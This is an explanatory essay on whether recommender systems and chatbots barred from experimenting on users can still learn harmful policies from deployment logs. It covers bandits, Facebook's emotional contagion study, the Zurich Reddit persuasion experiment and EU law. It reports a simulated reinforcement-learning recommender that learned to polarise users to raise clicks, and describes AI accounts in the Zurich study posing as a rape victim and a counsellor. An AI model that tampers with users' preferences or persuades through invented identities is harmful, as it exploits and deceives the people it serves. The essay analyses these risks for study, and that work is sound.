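# Whether AI systems that may not experiment on users can still learn harmful policies from deployment data

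## What does it mean to learn from users without experimenting on them?

A recommender system is a program that chooses what to show a person, such as the next video, the order of posts in a feed, or a product to display beside the one already in their basket. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that Facebook, YouTube and TikTok all rely on these programs. Most recommenders learn from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations, and some chatbots learn in a similar way from thumbs-up ratings.

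A program that learns what gets a response may end up getting responses in ways that harm the people responding, for instance by feeding a compulsion or hardening someone's politics. One possible safeguard is for companies to forbid the program to test tactics on its users. The argument is that it could then never find out which harmful tactics work. This is plausible, and some of the theory supports it, but whether it is right depends a good deal on what counts as a test.

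### How a recommender learns

When a reader opens a news feed, the system picks an article, the reader clicks or scrolls past, and the system records what happened. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) describes this cycle of arrival, choice and outcome as the typical use of learning algorithms on the web. Every so often, engineers retrain the system on millions of these records, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit them better, and replace the old version with the new one. Readers then respond to the articles the new version picks, so the next records depend partly on the system's own choices. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) says that regularly retraining live recommenders on data they influenced creates a feedback loop.

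The social network X published the code of its For You feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026). The code ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, which a model estimates from the user's past likes, replies and shares. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that engineers removed most of the hand-written rules that older feeds relied on.

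A few terms recur throughout the subject.

| Term | Meaning | In a news feed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule by which a system chooses what to show or say, given what it knows about the user | After two football stories, show a third |
| Deployment data, or logs | Records of what a system in use showed people and how they responded | "8:02, transfer rumour, clicked, stayed 40 seconds" |
| Logging policy | The policy that was running while the logs built up | Last month's version of the feed |
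| Reward | The number that training pushes up | One point per click |
| Exploration | Choosing an action in order to learn its effect, although another looks better now | Showing a football fan an opera review to see what happens |
| Myopic learning | Training that raises only the immediate reward | The headline most likely to get a click this minute |
| Long-horizon learning | Training that raises the total reward over many steps | A headline that may lose this click but brings the reader back all week |

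Long-horizon learning usually takes the form of reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to raise the rewards that follow its actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the standard version for media feeds. The system has a state (say, a tally of the user's recent clicks by topic), takes an action (an article), collects a reward and moves to a new state. A discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count, so that training aims to raise

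$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

When γ is 0, only the first term remains, so the learner is myopic. When γ is 0.9, a click ten steps away counts about a third as much as a click now. Recommenders were traditionally myopic, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards training them for long-term engagement.

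Whatever the horizon, logs record only how readers reacted to the articles they were shown. To find out whether another article would have done better, a learner needs cases in which similar readers saw different articles.

### Three sources of data

The cleanest way to get such cases is to randomise deliberately. In the simplest method, which *Sayer* (2021) calls epsilon-greedy, the system takes a random action a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise follows the deployed policy. With ε at 1%, a feed that serves a million articles a day picks about 10,000 of them at random. A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly divided groups of users, are another example. Because these methods choose at random, the engineers know the odds of every action and can correct for them. Raghavan and colleagues note that data from a system that randomises each choice independently are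 enough to simulate a run of any other learning algorithm for one-off choices, though the amount of data needed grows as the odds of the least likely action shrink.

Logs also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. An election fills the feed with politics for a week. Engineers release a new version on Wednesday, and the kind of reader who got celebrity gossip on Tuesday now gets crime. A chatbot picks its words partly by chance, so two people who ask the same question get different answers. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, worked out how a learner can use this incidental variation. Suppose a system always shows article *a* on one day and always shows article *b* on the next. Chance plays no part on either day. But if the same number of readers arrive each day, and the two days' readers are alike, then a learner can treat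 the combined logs as though the system had tossed a coin for every reader. More generally, for policies π₁ to π_T running one after another, the logs are equivalent on average to those of a single randomising policy,

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(a\mid x),$$

where *x* is what the system knows about the reader and π(a|x) is the chance that such a reader sees *a*. Strehl and colleagues estimated these chances from the logs and used them to judge policies other than the ones that had run, and they tried the method on data from an online advertising company. The weak spot is the assumption that readers arrive alike. If the second day was election day, the comparison credits the article with what the election did.

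A learner can also get the evidence it needs from differences between readers. In *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) studied a greedy learner, which always takes the option that currently looks best and never explores. They proved that with two options and a sufficiently varied stream of people, its losses grow no faster than those of the best learners that do explore. Each option keeps looking best for somebody, so evidence about both keeps coming in. Without that variety, the greedy learner can settle on the wrong option for good. The favourable case seems to arise in practice too. Bastani and colleagues cite a later comparison on 524 public datasets in which the greedy learner beat a wide range of rivals on more than 400. These results cover only one-off choices, where what a person sees now doesn't affect how anyone responds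 later, so they don't show a learner finding out how to steer somebody over weeks.

Learning from logs is hard when the rule for choosing content never varies. Suppose that for years a feed shows sport to every man under thirty and politics to everyone else. The logs then contain no data on how young men respond to politics, so any conclusion about that must be extrapolated from other groups. Few commercial feeds are likely to go unchanged for that long, because companies regularly retrain them.

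A ban on experiments covers deliberate randomisation. It need not cover the election, the Wednesday release or the variety of readers, so a company that obeys the ban will still collect varied logs. This is usually called passive data collection, which means recording the results of actions that someone chose for reasons other than learning. But *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses "passive" for any logging policy that engineers fix before collection starts. The best such policy in its analysis picks actions uniformly at random, which a ban on experiments may forbid.

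### The sceptical argument

Relying on such a ban to prevent harmful policies requires a definition of "harmful". The workable definition is that a policy is harmful if it leaves users worse off than a reasonable alternative would have. Intent is a poor test, because the people who chose the reward may have meant well and it is unclear that a training process has motives at all. Whether influence without intent can count as manipulation is a separate question. The reward is also a poor test, because the same rise in clicks and browsing time can come from a better understanding of what people want or from a better ability to exploit their lapses of judgement, as *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) points out.

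Not every change in a person is a harm, since tastes change anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare the preferences users develop under a recommender with those they would develop if it picked at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They treat a large gap as a reason to investigate, which seems to be about as much as the comparison can support.

With that in place, the sceptic's argument runs as follows.

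1. A system can discover a harmful policy only by trying harmful actions and recording what follows.
2. Deployed systems may not try harmful actions on their users.
3. So deployed systems cannot learn harmful policies.

Two results support the claim that discovery requires trying. Raghavan and colleagues cite a very general result that a learner choosing between two options of uncertain value has a fixed chance of permanently missing the better one if it never explores. Xiao and colleagues proved that when rewards depend on a long chain of choices, passive learning can need exponentially more data than active learning. But the logs may already contain harmful actions taken by an editor or an earlier version of the system. A harmful policy may also consist entirely of actions that nobody would object to individually. For example, one article from the other side of politics is ordinary reading,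 and any harm would come from the order and number of such articles. A model may also be able to extrapolate beyond the policies in its logs. In simulations, a model that Carroll and colleagues trained only on past logs roughly predicted how users' preferences would move under a recommender that the logs did not contain.

The claim that systems may not try harmful actions is partly about ethics and law. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one, because today's user may get a worse result so that the system can serve later users better. Bastani and colleagues add a commercial objection, that testing the wrong advertisement on someone can lose that customer permanently. Raghavan and colleagues warn that exploration may be unethical or even illegal in areas such as medicine,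 but they also report that it is widely used. A ban on exploration forbids choosing an action in order to learn from it, but the system can still show something harmful because it looks best at the time, and the logs still record the result.

The conclusion may not follow even if both premises are true. A system that needs far more data may still be able to learn, and the largest platforms have a great deal of data. The argument is also about a single system that learns once, but retraining produces a series of systems, each generating logs that the previous one could not have.

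### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose the logs show that a reader who used to click on a bit of everything now clicks almost only on politics. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that repeated retraining makes it hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its reward.

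The system may have a biased estimate of a person who has not changed. Strehl and colleagues describe logs in which one advertisement appears a million times and another a hundred times. A learner that has to fit both will fit the common one well and the rare one poorly, and may then choose the rare one because of a bad estimate.

A recommendation can also reinforce itself. If the feed overestimates the reader's interest in politics, it shows her more politics, collects more political clicks because there is little else to click on, and retrains on those clicks. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* reports simulations in which retraining on such data made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them. This can happen without changing the reader's tastes, so she would still choose the same articles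 from a complete newspaper.

A policy that changes people over time is different, because the newspaper would no longer bring back the old habits. Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation of such a policy. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each post from the opposing side raises the user's chance of clicking later posts from their own side, up to 75%. This rule heavily simplifies field research on backlash to opposing views.

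Given these rates, a myopic learner would show left-wing posts from the start and average 12 clicks (30 × 0.4). Suppose that *k* right-wing posts are enough to take the user to the ceiling. Showing those first, then left-wing posts, yields about 0.1*k* + 0.75(30 − *k*) clicks, which is more than 12 whenever *k* is 16 or less. The reinforcement learner that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained found a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session profiling left-leaning users, showed them mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse for right-leaning users. The centrist, whom the polarising rule did not affect, got posts that matched their existing tastes.

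Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering, and they distinguish between systems that could learn it and systems that exploit it. A system could learn it if the system can influence users' later preferences and would gain reward by doing so. A system exploits it if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Many systems might be able to learn user tampering but never exploit it. The simulated learner did exploit it, but it trained directly on simulated users with a built-in weakness and could show them anything. A ban on experiments is supposed to remove that freedom.

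## What limits deliberate experiments on users, and how tightly?

No general rule stops a company from experimenting on the people who use its products, and large companies do it constantly. Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each ran more than ten thousand online experiments a year, some involving millions of people, according to Thomke (2020), *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year*. Uber's data scientists, quoted in an article from Imperial College London, said in 2018 that over 1,000 experiments were running on their platform at any given time. Both figures predate the boom in chatbots. Many of these tests probably compare mundane things like button colours and checkout pages, but a test of two ranking rules also changes what people read while it runs.

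So, contrary to the premise, the industry does allow deployed systems to experiment on users. Research ethics, a few laws, and the software itself set limits, but each covers only some experiments.

### When an algorithm assigns the treatments

In an ordinary A/B test, engineers decide in advance how to split users between groups, while a bandit algorithm changes the split as responses come in. The name comes from a gambler deciding which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, to play next without knowing their payouts.

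One widely used version is Thompson sampling. The algorithm tracks an estimate of each option's reward and how uncertain that estimate is. When a user arrives, it draws a random number for each option from its range of plausible rewards, shows the option with the highest draw, records the response and updates the estimate. An option with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. An option that keeps doing badly is shown less and less often.

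A bandit can be better for the people in an experiment than a fixed split. If 100,000 people take part in an even A/B test, 50,000 of them get the worse version, whereas a bandit moves most of them to the better one once the difference becomes clear. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) traces the method to the design of "ethical" medical trials, which were meant to yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Businesses also like bandits because less traffic goes to the worse version, which is roughly the argument of *Experiments Inspired by Slot Machines Promise Bigger Research Payoffs* (Gilbert, 2024).

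The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) calls bandits a common strategy in online experiments, along with "ramp-up", in which engineers give a new version to a few users and then to more. According to the post, changing the share of users who get each version partway through an experiment can bias the result. Suppose versions A and B are equally good, and readers click 10% of the time on Friday and 20% on Saturday. A thousand readers arrive each day. On Friday 900 of them get A and 100 get B, and on Saturday 500 get each. A then collects 190 clicks from 1,400 readers (13.6%) and B collects 110 from 600 (18.3%). B looks about a third better only because a larger share of its readers came on Saturday.

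In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) raised early ethical objections to handing this process to an algorithm. They used three principles from medical research ethics: respect for persons, which they read as protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or keeping the risk to users low; and justice, or sharing the risk fairly. Ordinary A/B tests already strain these principles, since few users know they are in one. Bird and colleagues argued that autonomous experimentation carries risks of its own, that these had received too little attention, and that companies were already trying the technique on a massive scale. According to the related Microsoft Research project page, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), there had been very little debate about how such experiments are designed, even among scientists.

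Consent and review are both harder with a bandit than with a planned test. Engineers could, in principle, tell the people in a planned test that half of them will see one page and half will see another. With a bandit, what each user sees depends on how earlier users responded, so a consent form could describe the procedure but not the treatment. Similarly, a review committee can look at two versions of a page, but it can't look at every combination of user and article that an algorithm might try. The burden may also fall unevenly on users, because the algorithm experiments most where its estimates are least certain.

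A platform can also experiment on users without assigning them to treatments. *Exploration and Persuasion* studies a platform that only sends messages and leaves the choice to users. The messages and choices together still amount to a bandit algorithm, because what the platform tells people affects which options they try. A rule against assigning users to treatments would not cover a site that nudges some users towards an untested product by calling it popular.

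### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute over experiments on users concerns *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For a week in January 2012, the researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 Facebook users, without telling them, to find out whether the emotions in people's feeds affect the emotions they express.

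Kramer and colleagues ran two experiments side by side. In one, Facebook's software hid some posts that contained a positive word, and in the other it hid some that contained a negative word. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. More posts contained a positive word (46.8%) than a negative one (22.4%), so hiding positive posts shortened the feed more. To allow for this, they gave each experiment its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. They then counted the emotional words in what users wrote.

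Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand than their controls, and 0.4 more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. These effects are tiny. The largest is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and the researchers could detect it only because around 155,000 people in each condition posted something. Word counts are also a crude measure of mood, so the claim that emotions themselves spread goes somewhat beyond the data.

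People whose feeds lost positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words altogether, a result that got less attention but may matter more here. Facebook had run the experiment partly to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging, and this result suggests they are. A system rewarded for activity would therefore be rewarded for keeping emotional posts in the feed, whatever their effect on users' moods. The small shift in wording would be much harder to learn from ordinary logs, because a big news story could easily obscure it. The sceptic is therefore probably right that some effects on users are too faint to find without deliberate randomisation.

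The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. After an outcry, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. He did not retract the paper.

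### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran a bolder test on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. These deltas give researchers, or a learning algorithm, an unusually direct record of persuasion.

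*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the software worked. It assigned each new post at random to one of three methods:

- "Generic" replies came from language models that saw only the post.
- "Personalised" replies came from the same models, which also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model guessed these from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
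- "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on old comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the software drafted 16 replies and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted from a false account. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but posters later deleted more than half, leaving 478 for analysis.

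| Source of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The large gap between the models and the humans may reflect more than persuasive skill. The experiment randomised posts among the three AI methods, but not between AI and people. The human figure includes every direct reply, regardless of quality, while each AI reply was selected from 16 candidates. Moderators also found that some of the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). An invented life story may persuade where the argument alone would not. Finally, a delta records only that someone said they had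 changed their mind, in a forum that rewards open-mindedness, and the change may not last.

The comparison among the three methods is more relevant to learning from records. The model trained on past successes did about half as well as models without that training. This doesn't show that such training is useless, since the generic and personalised replies drew on two other models as well as GPT-4o, and copying the style of winning comments is a weak way to learn why they won. But the generic models reached 17% without learning anything from this forum during the experiment. Their persuasiveness was already there or came from the instructions and the tournament, so forbidding experiments on users would not have removed it.

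The abstract says the university's ethics committee approved the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to obey Reddit's rules. The researchers did neither. The university told 404 Media, in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee's decisions are not legally binding. It also said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, though the moderators reported that the university had formally warned the principal investigator. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers first defended the deception as necessary, then apologised, and they decided not to publish.

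The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly give data to researchers but could not accept "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". They contrasted the Zurich team with OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. By their standard, learning from records of who persuaded whom is acceptable.

### What the law requires

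Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the closest thing to a legal ban on harmful steering. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. A technique is banned only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers AI systems in general, so a news feed or a chatbot can fall under it.

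Article 5 restricts what a system does to people, regardless of how the system learned to do it. It allows a randomised test of two harmless headlines, but a policy learned entirely from old logs could violate it. The word "effect" means that good intentions may not be a defence. The word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about whether a tactic that nobody designed is covered. It would also be hard to prove that a sequence of ordinary news articles caused significant harm.

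The Act's rules on consent to experiments are much narrower. Articles 60 and 61 deal with testing in real-world conditions before a product goes on the market. Testers generally need people's freely given, informed consent and must let them withdraw. The rules cover the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as software for screening job applicants, marking exams or scoring credit. The list includes systems intended to sway votes but not ordinary news feeds or shopping recommenders, and a feed that millions already use is past the pre-market stage anyway. The timetable that lawmakers adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these articles.

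In the United States, the main rules on research with human subjects are called the Common Rule. They normally require informed consent and review by an ethics board, but they bind federal agencies and the institutions whose research those agencies fund. Verma's note on the Facebook study pointed out that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not stop academics from using the data. Journals can set their own conditions, as Verma's did, but a company can avoid them by not publishing its results.

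Some critics would close the gap by widening the definition of an experiment. Linnet Taylor, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, argues that companies now treat software as permanently unfinished, release it, and watch what happens to the people who use it. She wants regulators to count such data-driven testing as experimentation. Under her definition, releasing a retrained feed would be an experiment on everyone who opens it. A ban on experiments in this broad sense would give the sceptic's argument a much better premise, but it would also rule out most of the ways companies now update their products.

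### Limits inside the algorithm

Engineers can also restrict what an algorithm may try. The simplest way is to list forbidden actions, if somebody can write the list. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) addresses the case where nobody can write it, but a person can recognise a bad choice when they see one. Its example is a parent setting up a film service for a child.

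Their algorithm learns in two stages. In the first, it suggests films to the parent, who marks each one as acceptable or not, and it builds up an estimate of what the parent would allow. In the second, it recommends films to the child and learns from the child's responses, with no further word from the parent. It ranks each film by a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = \sigma \times \text{estimated reward} + (1-\sigma)\times \text{estimated acceptability},$$

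where the designer sets σ between 0 and 1. At 0 the algorithm follows only what it learned from the parent, and at 1 it follows only the child's responses. In tests on data from two applications, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the algorithm could stay within the constraints without losing much reward.

The recommendation depends heavily on σ, though. Suppose a horror film has an estimated reward of 0.9 and an acceptability of 0.1, while a cartoon has 0.5 and 0.9. Ignoring the random draws, the cartoon wins by 0.7 to 0.5 when σ is 0.5, but the horror film wins by 0.74 to 0.58 when σ is 0.8. Once σ exceeds two-thirds, the algorithm recommends the horror film despite its low acceptability to the parent. The parent also judges films one at a time, so the method would not catch a harmful sequence of individually acceptable films.

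Another approach, the conservative bandit, explores only while its total reward stays above a floor. Balakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants to try new advertisements without letting revenue drop too far. If the floor is 99% of what the existing policy would earn, the firm can show an untested advertisement that might earn nothing to about 1 user in 100 without falling below the floor, and to more users if early results are good.

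This is a sensible way to protect revenue, but it does little for users if the reward itself encourages harm. A tactic that exploits people and raises clicks increases the total reward, so the floor doesn't block it, and the extra clicks leave room for more exploration. To protect users with a floor, engineers would have to measure users' welfare directly, which is much harder than counting clicks.

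### The case for experimenting

Some ethicists think the usual suspicion of experiments is misplaced. Meyer (2015) called this suspicion the "A/B illusion". She and Christopher Chabris argued that it is sometimes more ethical to run an experiment without consent than to trust one's intuition and impose version A on everyone. If nobody knows whether A is good, imposing it on everyone also puts their interests at risk, and people may learn little from it.

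In a 2019 paper with 16 studies and 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues tested whether people think this way. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. The director could print the steps on doctors' badges, hang them on a poster, or randomly assign patients to doctors with the badge or rooms with the poster and see which group does better. People tended to accept either the badge or the poster for everyone, but many objected to the comparison. Professionals in the relevant fields showed the same pattern.

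Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that averages can produce this pattern even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose half of the participants rate the badge 5 and the poster 3, and the other half do the reverse, so each policy averages 4. If everyone gives the experiment the same rating as the policy they like less, it averages 3. Meyer and colleagues answered that this does not explain all of their data, because some people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked least. In a 2020 follow-up study, the same people were asked about both policies and the experiment, and again some approved of both policies but objected to comparing them. Some people do seem to object to experiments themselves, but the gap between averages is a poor guide to how many.

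The argument applies less clearly to a news feed. The hospital and its patients both want to know which method prevents infections. A platform that tests two feeds usually wants to know which gets more clicks, and that feed may be worse for users. The case for running a test is much stronger when it measures harm.

Public dislike of experiments can also push companies to launch changes without testing them, which is no safer for users. A company that fears another scandal can release a new feed to everyone and compare this month's clicks with last month's. It then exposes all of its users to the change instead of half, and learns less about why they behaved as they did. Their responses still go into the logs for the next round of training.

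## Can a recommender shape behaviour without intending to mislead?

A recommender can make people angrier or more partisan even if nobody at the company intends it and the software contains no plan to mislead. The system is under pressure to change people's state of mind whenever one state yields more reward than another and its recommendations have some effect on which state people are in.

A reader might click one post in ten when she is calm, whatever the subject, including the latest outrage by a rival party. After seeing five posts about such outrages she is angry, and while she is angry she clicks three in ten of them. She is also easier to predict, because the feed now has one kind of post that reliably beats a 10% click rate, which no post could do before.

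### How training gets there

Over a session of 30 posts, ordinary articles get about 3 clicks from this reader. Outrage posts get about 8: half a click from the first five posts and 7.5 from the other 25. If the reward is total clicks, training shifts the policy towards outrage, as it would towards anything else that raised the reward. The calculation uses only a list of posts and a list of clicks, with no term for the reader's anger or beliefs, and every post could be true. A large neural network might form an internal representation of her mood, but the argument doesn't depend on one.

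It depends on the learner coming across the outrage sequence, by trying it, finding it in old records or extrapolating to it. It also depends on recommendations changing people. The Facebook experiment on emotional contagion found only a tiny effect on the words people used. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite other studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected users' beliefs and preferences. They also think it plausible that angry posts and clickbait spread partly because recommenders learned that such posts get clicks. Platforms have had to deliberately demote this material, which fits that explanation, but people may also simply write and share a lot of angry posts.

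*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that gives a clearer case of an unintended effect. A platform ran a content-moderation campaign for a social good and randomised which users it reached. The recommender treated the behaviour the campaign prompted as ordinary evidence of taste and changed the mix of categories in people's feeds. Users remained more engaged after the campaign ended, which the platform had not set out to cause, though higher engagement isn't necessarily a harm.

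### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Influence is the broadest term and covers any effect on what a person does, thinks or feels. A weather forecast influences people who take an umbrella because of it. A preference shift is a change in what someone wants or chooses, and it may be welcome, as when a reader starts following chess because her feed showed her a good match.

Deception is narrower, because most definitions require the deceiver to intend to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. True statements can serve this purpose. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. The angry feed probably does not deceive by these definitions, since a click predictor has no view about which beliefs are false.

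Manipulation is the hardest to define. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as one form of it and sort the competing definitions by how they handle incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Whether the angry feed counts as manipulation depends on which of these a definition requires.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward during training. The feed has an incentive to anger the reader because angering her raises total clicks from 3 to 8. This incentive would disappear if posts could not affect her mood, and shrink if the reward covered too few posts for the gain to outweigh the effort. But a system may never act on an incentive if it lacks the data or training. It can also do something manipulative by chance, without an incentive, so incentives alone can't define manipulation.

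Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. They also discuss two definitions that are more exact and that classify the angry feed differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended, roughly, if the system took it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. The feed would meet this definition if it chose outrage posts because it estimated that they would earn the most clicks. Under Ashton's definition, a system intends a result only if it can observe the result, foresee that its action will cause it, and benefit from it. A feed that records only clicks cannot observe anger, so it might intend the clicks but not the anger.

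Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Someone reading a feed probably knows that software picks the posts she sees. She may not know that the selection makes her angrier, and the engineers may not know either. Her awareness is hard to measure, because asking people whether a feed has made them angry encourages them to say yes.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, because people who know about an influence are either persuaded, if they accept it, or coerced, if they don't. This seems to leave out some cases. Someone may know that her feed makes her furious, wish it didn't, and keep scrolling though nobody is forcing her. Ashton and Franklin's *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* sides with philosophers who think people can be manipulated even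 when they know about it and understand how it works.

Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires a comparison. The reader is angrier than she was last month, but a real scandal may have broken since, and a good newspaper would have angered her too. She could also be compared with someone whose feed was random or chronological, or who had no feed. Each comparison may give a different answer, and choosing between them involves a judgement about how angry a citizen ought to be.

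### Does manipulation require intent?

Many philosophers would say that manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues, for instance, define it as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting their weaknesses. A feed with no intentions cannot manipulate anyone under that definition, so a critic could say that the worry about manipulative recommenders rests on a misuse of the word "manipulation".

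"Manipulation" may be the wrong word when a recommender doesn't intend to mislead, but the content it selects would make a reader just as angry. *Understanding or Manipulation*, a benchmark study by Zhu and colleagues, sets intent aside for this reason, arguing that users are harmed equally either way. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to people, instead defines manipulation by whose interests the influence serves, and notes that it can begin with a design goal such as maximising engagement. Some philosophers also require less than full intent. Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, requires only that manipulators have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that rewards clicks without checking how its feed gets them might well meet that standard.

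Intent still matters for some purposes, since courts and users may blame a company more for planned harm than for accidental harm. Intent also helps distinguish a bad recommendation that came up once at random from one the system makes whenever doing so serves its objective. But a system can reliably fall into a harmful pattern without intending harm, and that is enough to count as learning a harmful policy. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible in either case.

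Dropping intent creates a problem, however. Some researchers would be suspicious of any influence that a system has an incentive to exert. Carroll and colleagues object that a program for ordering maths exercises to help students learn has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it. The angry feed and the maths tutor therefore have the same kind of incentive, and only a judgement about harm can distinguish them.

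### Causal influence diagrams

Researchers can check for an incentive before training anything by drawing a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that matters, such as the reader's mood. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first affects the second. For the angry feed, one chain of arrows is

$$\text{post today} \;\to\; \text{mood tomorrow} \;\to\; \text{click tomorrow} \;\to\; \text{reward}$$

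When a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from a decision through some variable to a reward, the system may have an instrumental control incentive on that variable, meaning it may be able to get more reward by controlling it. If no such chain exists, the diagram rules the incentive out. The diagram doesn't show the strength or direction of the effect, so if happy readers clicked more, the same arrows would describe a feed with an incentive to cheer people up.

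The hard part is deciding what the diagram should include. Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to show why recorded clicks are not enough. Alice and Bob are students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each person's actual interests. Since reading can change those interests, it also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the hidden variable, which completes the chain from recommendations to later rewards.

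Their counterfactual test for user tampering, outlined earlier, asks what would happen without that arrow. Let π be the policy that training produced, and π′ the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change users. The system exploits user tampering if

$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s) \quad \text{for at least one state } s.$$

In the example, π′ is trained on a reader who stays calm whatever she sees. Outrage posts would then get her usual 10%, so training would not favour them. If the real policy opens with five outrage posts every time, it probably does so because angering her increases its reward.

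The test's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on what the system wants or knows. But it is too broad. A feed that shows a beginner easy chess puzzles so that she will enjoy harder ones later would fail it. So might a system that adapts to changes in people's tastes without planning them. Suppose people who see ten gardening articles come to like gardening. A system that predicts only the next click would learn this and show them an eleventh, but it might not if tastes were fixed. Failing the test therefore shows that a policy responds to its own influence on people, but someone still has to decide whether that influence is bad.

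### The user-tampering simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on the simulated news readers described earlier, who see 30 political posts and become more partisan when they see posts from the other side. The population had five types of reader.

| User type | Chance of clicking a left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
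| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

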